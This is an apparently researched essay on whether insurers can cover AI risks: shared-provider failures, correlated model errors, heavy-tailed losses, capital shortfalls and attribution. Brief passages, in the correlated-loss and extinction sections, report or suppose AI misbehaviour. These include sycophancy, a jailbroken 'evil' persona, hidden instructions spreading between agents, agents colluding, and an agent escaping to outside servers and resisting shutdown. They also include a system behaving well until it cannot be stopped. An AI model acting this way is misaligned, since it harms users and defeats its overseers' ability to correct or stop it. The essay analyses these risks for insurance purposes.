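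The capital rule also has a weakness here, because the required capital depends heavily on the estimated chance of a failure. If the insurer put that chance at 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 100, the 1-in-200 year would no longer include a failure. The required capital would fall from $4.9 billion to less than $26 million, even though a failure would still ruin the insurer. No existing record of AI failures is long enough to show which estimate is right.

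### What policyholders have in common

Trout and colleagues identify several sources of accumulation risk in AI, the most obvious being shared model providers. They report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments, so a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models.

Spending has since become more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's report on business use of AI, estimates each provider's share of what enterprises spend on access to models through programming interfaces:

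| Provider | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All three | 88% | 95% |

The chance that two randomly chosen dollars of this spending went to the same one of these providers was about 28% in 2025 and 41% in 2026. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and it surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the report. Shares of spending also give most weight to the heaviest users, while an insurer with many small policyholders needs to know how many of them use each provider.

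Usage is more spread out than spending. Menlo finds that open-source models receive 4% of spending but handle 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports a faster change at the data company Databricks. The share of its traffic going to open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. Databricks counts only traffic to models it hosts, so its customers may not be typical.

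A company that runs its own copy of a model is safe from a bad update or an outage at the developer. But a flaw in the model itself remains in every copy until the company running that copy replaces it. The open-weight market is also concentrated. 岳 reports that Moonshot's Kimi family of models accounts for 61% of US companies' spending on open-source models.

One decision can change an AI model for many people at once. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o meant to make it more agreeable. Many users found it sycophantic, for instance because it reinforced people's delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update a week later. Trout and colleagues mention no insured losses from the episode. The model kept working throughout, so an outage monitor would not have detected the problem. If the update had instead made the model slightly too likely to approve structural drawings, engineering firms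 might have relied on faulty checks for a week before anyone noticed.

A provider can also change many companies' risks by retiring a model they depend on or by releasing a more capable one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. That sort of ability raises the risk of a cyberattack even for companies that don't use AI.

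Policyholders with different model providers may still share a cloud host. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, according to Trout and colleagues. Policyholders may also share applications and tools. Security researchers found a flaw that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have exposed customer records.

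Some weaknesses affect systems from more than one provider. An attacker might poison data that several developers train on, or write a hidden instruction that spreads from agent to agent. A flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, could expose agents built on any model. So far researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss.

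A change in the law can cause losses across an insurance pool without any technical failure. If an appeals court widened the liability of companies that deploy AI, thousands of unrelated deployers could owe more on the same day. Trout and colleagues point out that unexpected changes in legal doctrine contributed to the near-collapse of US liability insurance in the 1980s. Of the sources of correlated loss they list, legal change has the clearest precedent for serious damage to insurers.

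The evidence is thinnest for losses from interactions among many AI agents. Agents might fail to coordinate, work against each other, or collude, and feedback could spread the problem. Trout and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. Nobody knows how often something like this might cause insured losses, and Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

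### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Spreading policyholders across providers protects an insurer only if the providers' models fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set, mostly with ten possible answers, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

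Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, insurers should see fewer claims in an ordinary year, but the errors that remain are more likely to appear across the whole market.

Later studies also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For almost every question,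 at least one model gave the right answer, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

These correlations describe models answering the same question, but two policyholders rarely ask the same one, so the correlations should not go straight into the formula for an insurance pool. A hospital and a builder could use models with a correlation of 0.8 and still have nearly independent losses.

The findings matter more when policyholders do similar work. If every leading model misread the same tax rule, accountants would make the same error on their clients' returns whichever provider they used, and their insurer could receive hundreds of similar claims over the following years.

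Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation comes closest to this situation. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated up to 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, the figure was around 20%. Many of those applicants were presumably poor matches for the job, whom fair screening would also have rejected everywhere. But if the models shared an unlawful bias, every applicant with the disfavored characteristic could have a claim against all 20 employers.

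### Is a shared model a new insurance problem?

Leung and colleagues compare widespread AI failures with hurricanes, pandemics and power cuts, which also cause correlated losses. But those events start outside the insured businesses, and losses grow with something measurable, such as wind speed. An AI model may get worse at one class of question without any visible event or any scale for rating the decline. Reinsurers can also balance storms in Florida against earthquakes in Japan, but customers in both places may use the same provider's model, so one failure could affect them all.

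By Leung and colleagues' six criteria, a shared-model failure is random enough, and policyholders cannot cause it themselves. It most clearly fails the criteria of independence and price. Leung and colleagues argue that a premium covering the correlated loss would be more than any plausible buyer would pay.

That is true in the example pool when a failure hits half the policyholders. When it hits 2%, the premium rises by only about $440, or 3%. Whether ordinary insurance can cover failures of shared models therefore depends on what share of policyholders would suffer a loss at the same time. The provider's market share is the upper limit, and there are several reasons to expect a lower figure.

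**Backup providers.** Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep a second provider ready to take over, though they cite no survey for this. Such a backup would often work during an outage. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis of user complaints about four AI services by Ookla, which monitors internet performance. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of complaints. In the first quarter of 2026, Claude had 39 such days, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had 12 combined. So on at least 27 of Claude's 39 days, none of the other three services had a similar spike in complaints.

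A second provider is less useful if nobody has prepared the switch. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a working application, 70% said it took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost none. Most were planned replacements rather than emergencies. A backup that engineers have already tested should take over much faster, but a company that has only signed up with a second provider probably does not have one.

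An organisation that uses several AI models may still have no backup if one fails. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) reports a survey by the software company F5, which found that organisations rely on seven models on average and that 52% chain or orchestrate several. If a task needs three models in a row and each works 99% of the time, the chain works only about 97% of the time. Even a backup model may fail for the same reason as the original. The Business Index's newsletter article *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) describes a day when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down because of shared cloud infrastructure.

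Developers replace large parts of AI systems every few months, and Trout and colleagues think this lowers accumulation risk because a hidden flaw has less time to do harm. OpenAI's quick reversal of the GPT-4o update supports this view, although the update itself had introduced the problem. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, says that the precautions that prevent most routine losses, such as automatic security updates, may also make a very large one possible. It suggests that insurers who expect fewer ordinary claims may need to charge more for catastrophes.

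A flaw in a model does not harm everyone who uses it, because they use it for different tasks. If half an insurer's policyholders use one provider's model, but only 1 in 25 of them uses it for the affected task, the failure hits 2% of the pool. This variety is probably a general insurer's best protection. An insurer that specialises in, say, engineering firms has much less of it, because its policyholders use models for similar work.

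### What the CrowdStrike outage cost insurers

The best real-world test so far involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Airlines lost an average of $143 million each, and manufacturers $6 million. Delta put its own loss at $500 million, according to Fortune (2024). dig.watch's *Financial Times*, a summary of that newspaper's coverage, gives an estimate of about $15 billion for the damage to all companies.

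Insurers paid for only a small part of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. *A Closer Look* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, estimates the insured loss at $300 million to $1 billion, while CyberCube estimates $400 million to $1.5 billion, or 3–10% of the world's cyber premiums. Both firms made their estimates within weeks of the outage. A year later, industry sources told Insurance Insider US, for its article *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*, that the financial effect had been negligible, though they called the outage a "close call".

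Three things protected insurers. Cyber policies commonly start paying for lost business only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, and CrowdStrike issued a fix quickly enough for many companies to recover before that period ended. The cause was an accident, so there were no ransom demands and few investigation costs. Guy Carpenter also estimated that the failure affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. CrowdStrike sold mainly to large organisations, and most policyholders are small.

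The insured loss was also small because companies had kept much of the risk themselves. Parametrix expected policies to cover only 10–20% of the Fortune 500's losses, since large companies accept high deductibles and buy limits that are low compared with what an outage can cost. That left the companies to bear the other $4.3 billion to $4.9 billion.

CyberCube thought an event of this size was likely once every two to six years. In its model, losses in a 1-in-200 year reach 234% of premiums, which would be about $35 billion across a $15 billion market. The example pool would have the same ratio of losses to premiums if one failure hit 3.75% of policyholders, causing 375 losses of $1 million against premiums of $160 million. Insurers already sell cyber cover at that level of risk. By this rough comparison, they could also bear an AI failure that hit 4% of their policyholders, but not one that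 hit half.

Smaller shared failures may also happen often enough to matter. Guy Carpenter counts five between May 2023 and the CrowdStrike outage, including the attack on the health payments company Change Healthcare. It calls them "Kitty Cats", its term for small catastrophes. If all five fell in one contract year, they could cost insurers more than 10% of premiums. S&P Global (2025) reports a later ransomware attack on the MUSE software. An analyst at CyberCube said that attack on a single vendor led to many small and medium claims across dozens of insurers.

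This record weakens the claim that shared models are a wholly new problem. An outage at Anthropic or OpenAI would look much like an outage at a cloud company. Insurers have modelled cloud outages for years and could apply the same waiting periods and limits to AI outages.

The claim is stronger for a model that keeps running but gives worse answers. A waiting period would not limit the losses from a week of bad advice, because the business never stops and the losses arrive later as lawsuits. Companies also would not know when to switch to their backup. The CrowdStrike outage affected a small share of policyholders, but an AI failure could affect a larger share because small businesses use the leading AI models too. No failure of this kind has yet produced claims on a large scale, so any estimate of how many policyholders it would affect is still a guess.

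For now, insurers mostly avoid the question by excluding such failures and keeping policy limits low, two tools that Trout and colleagues call "blunt (but effective)". Leung and colleagues had listed exclusions for provider failures among the first signs that would confirm their view, but these exclusions are weak evidence because insurers also exclude risks they haven't learned to measure.

Low limits cap the size of each claim but not the number of claims. If 5,000 policyholders claim at once, a $1 million limit still leaves the insurer owing up to $5 billion. An exclusion keeps the insurer solvent, but it leaves all 5,000 companies to pay for their own losses.

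## What if the largest possible loss has no known limit?

In the example pool, every loss was $1 million, so the insurer only had to worry about how many came at once. Real losses vary in size, and for some AI failures nobody knows how large they could get. A chatbot's wrong answer might cost a company the price of an air ticket, while an agent controlling a power grid could cause a loss far larger than any past AI claim.

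### Heavy tails and the policy limit

A loss distribution has a heavy tail when rare, very large losses make up much of the average loss. The usual model is the Pareto distribution. It has a minimum loss m and an exponent a, which describes how quickly larger losses become rarer. Once a loss has happened, the chance that it is larger than some amount x is:

chance of a loss above x = (m/x)^a

A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If the minimum loss is $1 million and the exponent is 2, one loss in 100 is above $10 million and one in 10,000 is above $100 million. If the exponent is 1, one loss in 10 is above $10 million and one in 100 is above $100 million.

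When a is above 1, the average loss is m × a/(a − 1). Suppose an insurer pays each loss up to a policy limit L. Adding up the chances of exceeding every amount above L, then dividing by the average loss, gives the part that the policy leaves uncovered:

share of the expected loss above the limit = (1/a) × (m/L)^(a − 1)

The table uses a limit of $50 million, the highest for a standalone AI policy.

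| Exponent | Chance that a loss exceeds $50 million | Average loss | Insurer's average payment | Share above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,500 | $2 million | $2.0 million | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 350 | $3 million | $2.7 million | 9% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 74 | $11 million | $4.2 million | 61% |
| 1 | 1 in 50 | Infinite | $4.9 million | Effectively all |
| 0.7 | 1 in 15 | Infinite | $8.4 million | Effectively all |

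From the top row to the bottom, the insurer's average payment roughly quadruples, while the average harm rises from $2 million to infinity. The limit caps the insurer's payment at $50 million for each loss. The policyholder bears any harm above that, or the injured do if the policyholder cannot pay.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) illustrates an infinite average with the St Petersburg lottery, which pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the average payout, and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the average is infinite.

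Losses can't be infinite, because the world contains a finite amount of money, but that limit only helps in estimating the average loss if somebody knows what it is. With an exponent of 0.7, the average loss is $24 million if the limit is $1 billion, and about $208 million if it is $1 trillion. With an exponent of 2, the same change in the limit raises the average by about $1,000.

### Which exponent should an insurer assume?

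Chen and Wang collect exponents that researchers have estimated for other risks. The estimates are 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents. They are also 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, which are probably the most similar to AI losses.

Other studies of cyber risk disagree. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found exponents below 1 for losses from 2008 to 2020 and warned that this could make cyber risk uninsurable. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) estimated an exponent of 1.24 and concluded that cyber risk as a whole is insurable because the average loss is finite. About 32% of the expected loss would be above a $50 million limit if the exponent were 1.24, and effectively all of it would be if the exponent were below 1.

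Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of method. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) applied several methods to the same cyber data and got significantly different exponents. Most pointed to very heavy tails, which would imply exorbitant premiums if taken at face value.

A policy limit keeps an insurer's average payment finite at any exponent, so whether the average loss is finite matters less to insurers than these studies suggest. It still matters a great deal to anyone who has to bear the losses above the limit.

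The exponent is hard to estimate because only the largest losses carry much information about it. The best-known method, the Hill estimator, uses only the few largest losses on record, and Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1–5%. An insurer with 1,000 losses might therefore rely on 20 of them. If the true exponent were 1.1, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6, a range that includes both risks with an infinite average loss and fairly manageable ones.

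More data doesn't always make the tail exponent clear. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, applied the Hill estimator to property damage from all US natural disasters between 1960 and 2007 and could not tell whether the exponent was below 1 or between 1 and 2.

An insurer that ignores the exponent and uses the average of past losses will also misprice the risk, usually by charging too little. Suppose the true exponent is 1.1, so the average loss is $11 million. Half of all records of 100 losses will contain no loss above about $92 million, and the expected average in those records is only $4 million. Kousky and Cooke point out that with an exponent of 2 or below, the historical average remains unstable however many years it covers.

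All of this assumes that losses come from one unchanging distribution. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete without human help is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, an agent could handle tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at the start. Older losses then come from systems that companies no longer use, and an insurer that excludes those losses has even fewer large ones to estimate from.

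### Fewer incidents per use, larger worst losses

AIUC, which sells AI insurance, has tried to measure whether AI is becoming safer per use, as road-safety researchers count deaths per mile driven. Trout and colleagues describe the two indices it uses. The index of harm combines public incident reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about banned accounts and harmful content. The index of use combines user numbers, messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending.

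From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew about 3.8-fold and the usage index about 19-fold, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. The analysts recalculated the ratio after removing every possible combination of one or two data series, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions.

The robustness test doesn't fix weaknesses in the data. The index uses three annual data points and counts harms that companies prevented as well as harms that happened. A company that looks harder for misuse will also find more of it. Most of the usage data cover consumers, and businesses have good reason not to disclose their failures. The only comparison that takes both harm and usage figures from a single provider shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while its daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by about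 12%.

Even if the 80% figure is right, total incidents nearly quadrupled. The index also counts a minor incident the same as a ruinous one, so it contains no information about rare, extreme losses.

The worst losses appear to be growing. Trout and colleagues contrast the Air Canada chatbot's error in 2022 with a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that says it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements by Google's AI search. They expect some wrongful-death suits over chatbots could each settle for millions or tens of millions. They also cite research finding that AI's capabilities are improving faster than its reliability.

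However, the largest loss on record tends to grow as more losses are recorded, even when the risk has not changed. With a Pareto exponent of 1.1, a 3.8-fold rise in the number of losses would by itself make the largest one more than three times as big. The increase from an air fare to tens of millions is much greater than that, but the second figure is an allegation and neither case was chosen at random. The two cases therefore make a thicker tail plausible, but they are not enough to measure it.

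The two trends can both be real, and together they could leave an insurer's accounts looking healthy while the uninsured risk grows quickly. Suppose better models halve the chance of a loss while the exponent falls from 2 to 1.1. With a $50 million limit, the insurer's expected payments rise by only 7%, but the total expected harm nearly triples, and almost all of the increase is above the limit.

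### Charging for an unknown tail

An insurer who doesn't know the exponent can still set a price. The pool again has 10,000 policyholders, each with an independent 1% chance of a loss, but the losses now follow a Pareto distribution that starts at $1 million, and each policy has a $50 million limit.

| What the insurer believes | Expected payments | Capital needed for a 1-in-200 year | Price per policy before expenses |
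|---|---|---|---|
| The exponent is 2 | $198 million | about $90 million | about $20,000 |
| It is 2 or 1.1, equally likely | $311 million | about $340 million | about $33,000 |
| The exponent is 1.1 | $424 million | about $255 million | about $44,000 |

Uncertainty about the exponent raises the price by about $13,000, mostly because expected payments are higher and partly because the insurer needs extra capital. An unsure insurer needs more capital than one that knows the worse exponent, 1.1, is true, because it has collected smaller premiums and may still face the worse losses. A very cautious insurer might price as if 1.1 were certain.

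A firm confident that its exponent is 2 would then pay about 2.2 times its expected loss. In a model by Kousky and Cooke, even a homeowner with much of their wealth at risk would not pay much more than about twice the expected loss. Companies may accept a higher multiple if a customer or lender requires insurance, but the market becomes small once careful firms start to leave.

Even so, insurers may be able to cover part of the risk from AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that AI seems to pose risks as large and uncertain as nuclear power did at its introduction, and insurers learned to cover part of those. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a 1981 study which found that insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government-commissioned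 estimate at the time was one in 20,000. In 1992, another study compared both figures with the accident record and found the insurers' figure more accurate.

This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster without many past losses, but weaker evidence that they knew the true risk. A premium normally includes charges for capital and uncertainty, so unless the 1981 study removed them, they explain some of the apparent pessimism. An estimate can also be closer to the true risk than one in 20,000 and still be far from it.

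The nuclear insurers also had an easier question to answer. Because their policies had limits, they mainly needed to judge how often a serious accident would happen, rather than how bad the worst one could be. Trout notes that their pool has not substantially raised its maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. Their success in covering the first layer of losses from a nuclear disaster therefore supports AI policies with firm limits, but it is little evidence of who could cover the harm above those limits.

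Reactors also change slowly, and insurers inspect each site. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle from development to learning lessons from operation takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and 8 months for AI agents. They count the shorter cycle in AI's favour because insurers can learn faster, but what insurers learn also goes out of date faster.

In Trout's wider comparison, insurers coped with dangers they had recognised, even when they were uncertain about the numbers, but did badly with dangers they had overlooked. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily, partly because courts rejected their view that the policies excluded pandemics. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge.

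Insurers can foresee some AI disasters but may overlook others. They have had plenty of warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks, so they can at least start to price cyber policies for them. But a property or life insurer may have given AI no thought and still face claims if such an attack cuts off a region's power in winter.

### Why insurers hold too little capital for catastrophes

An insurer that knew the right price could still lack the money to pay a very large claim. Jaffee and Russell (1997), in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, argue that this problem is the main reason private catastrophe insurance fails in the United States. Premiums come in steadily, but losses come rarely and all at once, possibly in the first year, so the insurer needs a large fund from the day it sells the policies.

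Accounting and tax rules discouraged US insurers from building that fund, as Reimer explains in the article synopsis *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risk*. Accounting standards did not let insurers irrevocably set money aside for future disasters, and the government taxed the savings as profit. A company with a large pile of cash also attracted buyers who wanted to spend it on something else.

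Kousky and Cooke repeat an example of the tax problem. An insurer charges $1,000 a year to cover a one-in-ten chance of a $10,000 loss. In each year without a loss, a 35% tax leaves it $650. After nine such years it has saved $5,850, so it cannot cover a $10,000 loss in the tenth. Later tax refunds may return some of the money, but the insurer has to charge more from the start.

Insurers often respond to a disaster by withdrawing. Reimer reports that after the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, 93% of insurers either left the state's homeowners market or strictly limited the policies they would sell. State law required them to offer earthquake cover with homeowners insurance, so they could not drop only the earthquake cover.

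Insurers normally get around a shortage of capital by spreading a risk among several of them, but this fails if the risk has a heavy enough tail. If ten insurers each hold one independent Pareto risk with tail exponent a, and agree to each take a tenth of all ten, the chance that a particular insurer suffers a given very large loss changes by a factor of about 10^(1 − a). With an exponent of 2, the chance falls by 90%. With 1.1, it falls by only about 20%. With 0.7, it doubles, because each insurer is now exposed to ten possible disasters and even a tenth of one can be enormous.

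Policy limits cap each loss, which eventually restores the benefits of sharing risk, but it may take a great many insurers. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) shows how this can keep insurers from sharing risk even when the whole market has enough capacity to share it fully. Sharing with only a few others may make an insurer worse off, so nobody wants to start. The model requires heavy tails and limited liability, meaning that an insurer's owners lose no more than they invested. The paper suggests that a central agency might help get insurers to join together. More capital would not solve the problem if the insurers who own it still refuse to participate.

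Kousky and Cooke describe a further problem called tail dependence, in which two kinds of loss that are mostly unrelated in ordinary years may still reach their extremes together. In Florida, rivers often flood without high winds, and a windstorm may bring little flooding, but a severe hurricane brings both. Hurricane Katrina also led to claims for cargo, health, workers' compensation and floating casinos. An ordinary correlation coefficient may not show this dependence at all, because it averages over good and bad years.

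AI could cause losses in several lines of insurance at once. In most years, an insurer's professional liability claims from accountants have little to do with its cyber claims from hospitals. But if a very capable model helped criminals break into thousands of companies, the insurer could face cyber claims, lawsuits against directors and claims for lost business in the same month. An insurer that had counted on low claims in one of those lines to offset high claims in another would lose that protection.

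### How large a loss could the market absorb?

Trout and colleagues expect losses in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. They expect virtually no cover for losses above about $50 billion, which they call societal-scale. Their examples include an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped design, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape their operators' control.

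Insurers and reinsurers together hold far more capital than the $50 billion threshold, but that capital also backs their policies on homes, cars, ships and factories. A dollar that pays for an AI disaster cannot also pay for hurricane damage. Reserving $50 billion would also cost $3 billion a year at the 6% charge in the earlier examples, whether or not a disaster happened.

The threshold is best read as a rough judgment of how much insurers would risk on one kind of event. Estimates for cyber catastrophes are similar in size. Trout lists a 2023 estimate of $30 billion in insured US losses in a 1-in-250 year. Another estimate from the same year puts the wider damage to the US economy from a major cyberattack at $1.1 trillion over five years. The figures describe different scenarios and periods, but much of the gap exists because policies exclude or limit the worst losses.

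Two past disasters give a sense of scale:

| Disaster | Cost to the US in 2026 dollars | Multiple of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks | about $150 billion | 3 |
| COVID-19 pandemic | about $20 trillion | 400 |

Both of Trout and colleagues' totals include economic damage that most insurance would never pay for. The direct loss of life and property on September 11 accounted for about $56 billion, close to the threshold. Much of the rest came from frightened consumers and disrupted business. Insurers added to the damage by excluding terrorism from new policies, which grounded airlines and stopped construction projects whose lenders required cover.

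Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. That would be at least 20 times the direct damage, whereas the total cost of the September 11 attacks was less than three times their direct damage. The researchers expect a deeper slump because investment in AI now drives much of US economic growth, and a loss of trust could abruptly end that investment. The multiple of 20 or more is a scenario rather than a forecast, and it depends more on how investors and governments react than on the accident.

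These sums far exceed the limit of any AI policy on sale. A company with a $50 million policy that caused a $50 billion loss would be insured for only 0.1% of it. If insurers raised that limit a hundredfold, the policy would still cover only 10%.

### Losses that no payment could compensate

Some experts warn that losing control of advanced AI could lead to human extinction. Extinction does not belong on the Pareto curve, because every loss on that curve has a price and leaves somebody to receive the money. Even after a disaster that killed millions, an insurer or a government could still support survivors and pay to rebuild. After extinction, nobody would be left to make or receive a payment, so no premium, policy limit or amount of capital could transfer the risk.

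An insurer also has no financial reason to price in the risk of human extinction. It would not exist to pay claims afterwards, so a higher probability of extinction does not raise its expected payments. If two AI developers were equally likely to cause ordinary accidents, but one was far more likely to end humanity, an insurer interested only in profit would charge them the same premium.

Trout and colleagues agree that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that insuring smaller, related risks may help control the risk of extinction. Suppose an AI agent copied itself to outside servers, resisted being shut down and disrupted a port for a week. An insurer that had to pay for the disruption would want to know how the agent escaped, and might require other developers to adopt better controls. Those controls could also make a worse escape less likely.

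How much this helps depends on whether smaller failures of the same kind come before the worst ones. If they do, insurers will have claims to learn from and a financial reason to act. But an AI system that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped would produce no claims beforehand, so the premium would give its developer no reason to look for the problem.

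## What if no one can show what caused the harm?

A loss far below any policy limit can still go unpaid if nobody can show what caused it. Attribution means establishing which system, party or act caused a harm, well enough for an insurer to pay a claim. It matters most for liability cover, because a liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes. If the pedestrian under the canopy can't show that the engineering firm was at fault, the firm owes nothing, so its insurer pays no compensation. The pedestrian bears the whole $8 million, even though the firm had bought $5 million of cover for such accidents.

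### Four ways attribution can fail

An AI tool can give a wrong answer without crashing or raising an alarm, and by the time anyone notices, the company may have deleted the records that could have shown what went wrong. Trout and colleagues say an investigator would want to see the system's inputs and outputs, its calls to other tools and the decisions in between. Some of this evidence may be outside the company's control. If an agent obeyed a hidden instruction on somebody else's web page, for example, the page may since have changed. Investigators might one day examine a model's internal activity to learn why it made a decision, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this will be practical soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are and model providers would have to reveal trade secrets.

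In other cases good records exist, but several companies' systems contributed to the harm and each company can plausibly blame another.

A third possibility is that people know how the harm happened but not who caused it. A criminal who uses a model through the provider's website leaves an account and a history of requests, but one who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private computer leaves the developer no such records. The victims may then have nobody to sue, even if they can reconstruct the attack in detail.

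Finally, a harm can be spread so widely that no one has a claim worth bringing. If a pricing agent overcharges two million people by $10 each, the total loss is $20 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $10. A class action can combine small claims if they are similar enough and the victims find out they were harmed. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in online information, have no identifiable victim.

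### One accident, four possible causes

Suppose a company manages an office building with an AI agent that it built on a model provider's model. The agent opens and closes the air vents through a software company's control tool, and it gets reports on outdoor air quality from a data company's agent. When wildfire smoke reaches the city, the data company's agent wrongly reports clean air, the building's agent opens the vents, and an office worker with asthma ends up in hospital with losses of $400,000. She works for a tenant and has no contract with any of the four companies.

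At first, people know only that the vents opened. The data may have been false, the model may have misread correct data, or the tool may have carried out the wrong command. Or the building manager may have set the agent up badly, for instance by telling it to put saving on cooling above everything else.

| Party | What it would have to show | Evidence that could settle the point |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker | At least one company was careless or supplied a defective product, and this made her ill | All the records below, none of which she holds |
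| Building manager | The data company sent a false reading | The message that the manager's agent received |
| Data company | Its reading was correct | Its sensor data and sent messages |
| Tool company | The tool did what the agent told it to do | The log of commands |
| Model provider | The model responded sensibly to what it received | The model's full input and output |

In an ordinary US civil case, a claimant has to show that her account is more likely true than not. Suppose an expert reviews the surviving evidence and gives false data a 40% chance of being the cause, the model 25%, the tool 20% and the set-up 15%. One of the four caused the harm, but none is more than 50% likely to be the cause, so the worker could lose against each company.

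A few records could change the result. If the tool's log contains a command to open the vents, the tool was not at fault, and the chance that false data caused the accident rises to 50% (40 ÷ 80), which is still not enough. An investigator might then give the model correct smoke readings many times and find that it always keeps the vents shut. That would rule out the model too and raise the chance of false data to 73% (40 ÷ 55), giving the worker a strong case against the data company. This test works only if the investigator can still run the same version of the model.

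The worker may have a simpler claim against the building manager. She could argue that a careful manager would not let an agent open the vents based on one unchecked reading. If a second source would have caught the error, she does not need to show why the first one was wrong. The tribunal in the Air Canada case similarly held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, regardless of why its chatbot gave the wrong answer.

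Missing evidence can therefore hurt the deployer more than the victim. To get its money back after paying the worker, the manager has to prove that the data company was at fault, and even then a liability cap in their contract may limit what it recovers. Without proof, the manager and its insurer bear the loss. But the worker bears the loss herself if the manager took reasonable care and she cannot prove a case against anyone else.

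### How the cause decides which policy pays

Attribution also affects which insurance policy pays after a court has found somebody liable. Leung and colleagues point out that people can describe the same AI loss as a bad model output, a compromised tool, a vendor's failure or a human decision, and each description could put the loss under a different policy. If a hacker altered the air-quality data, the building manager might claim on its cyber policy. If the manager made a careless decision, it would claim on its general liability policy. If the control tool failed, the tool company's technology E&O policy might pay.

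The manager's policy might also exclude failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues advise for now. To rely on that exclusion, the insurer would need to separate the model's mistakes from the manager's. Its claims adjuster might rerun the agent's prompts on the model alone, check any data the manager used to adjust the model, and look for instructions that pushed the agent towards a bad decision. Trout and colleagues call the exclusion "effectively unenforceable" unless the insurer has required policyholders to keep the necessary logs.

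An exclusion for everything "arising out of" generative AI is much easier to apply, because the insurer does not need to show which component failed. So insurers that cannot trace failures have a reason to prefer broad exclusions, even though such exclusions also remove cover for losses the insurers could afford.

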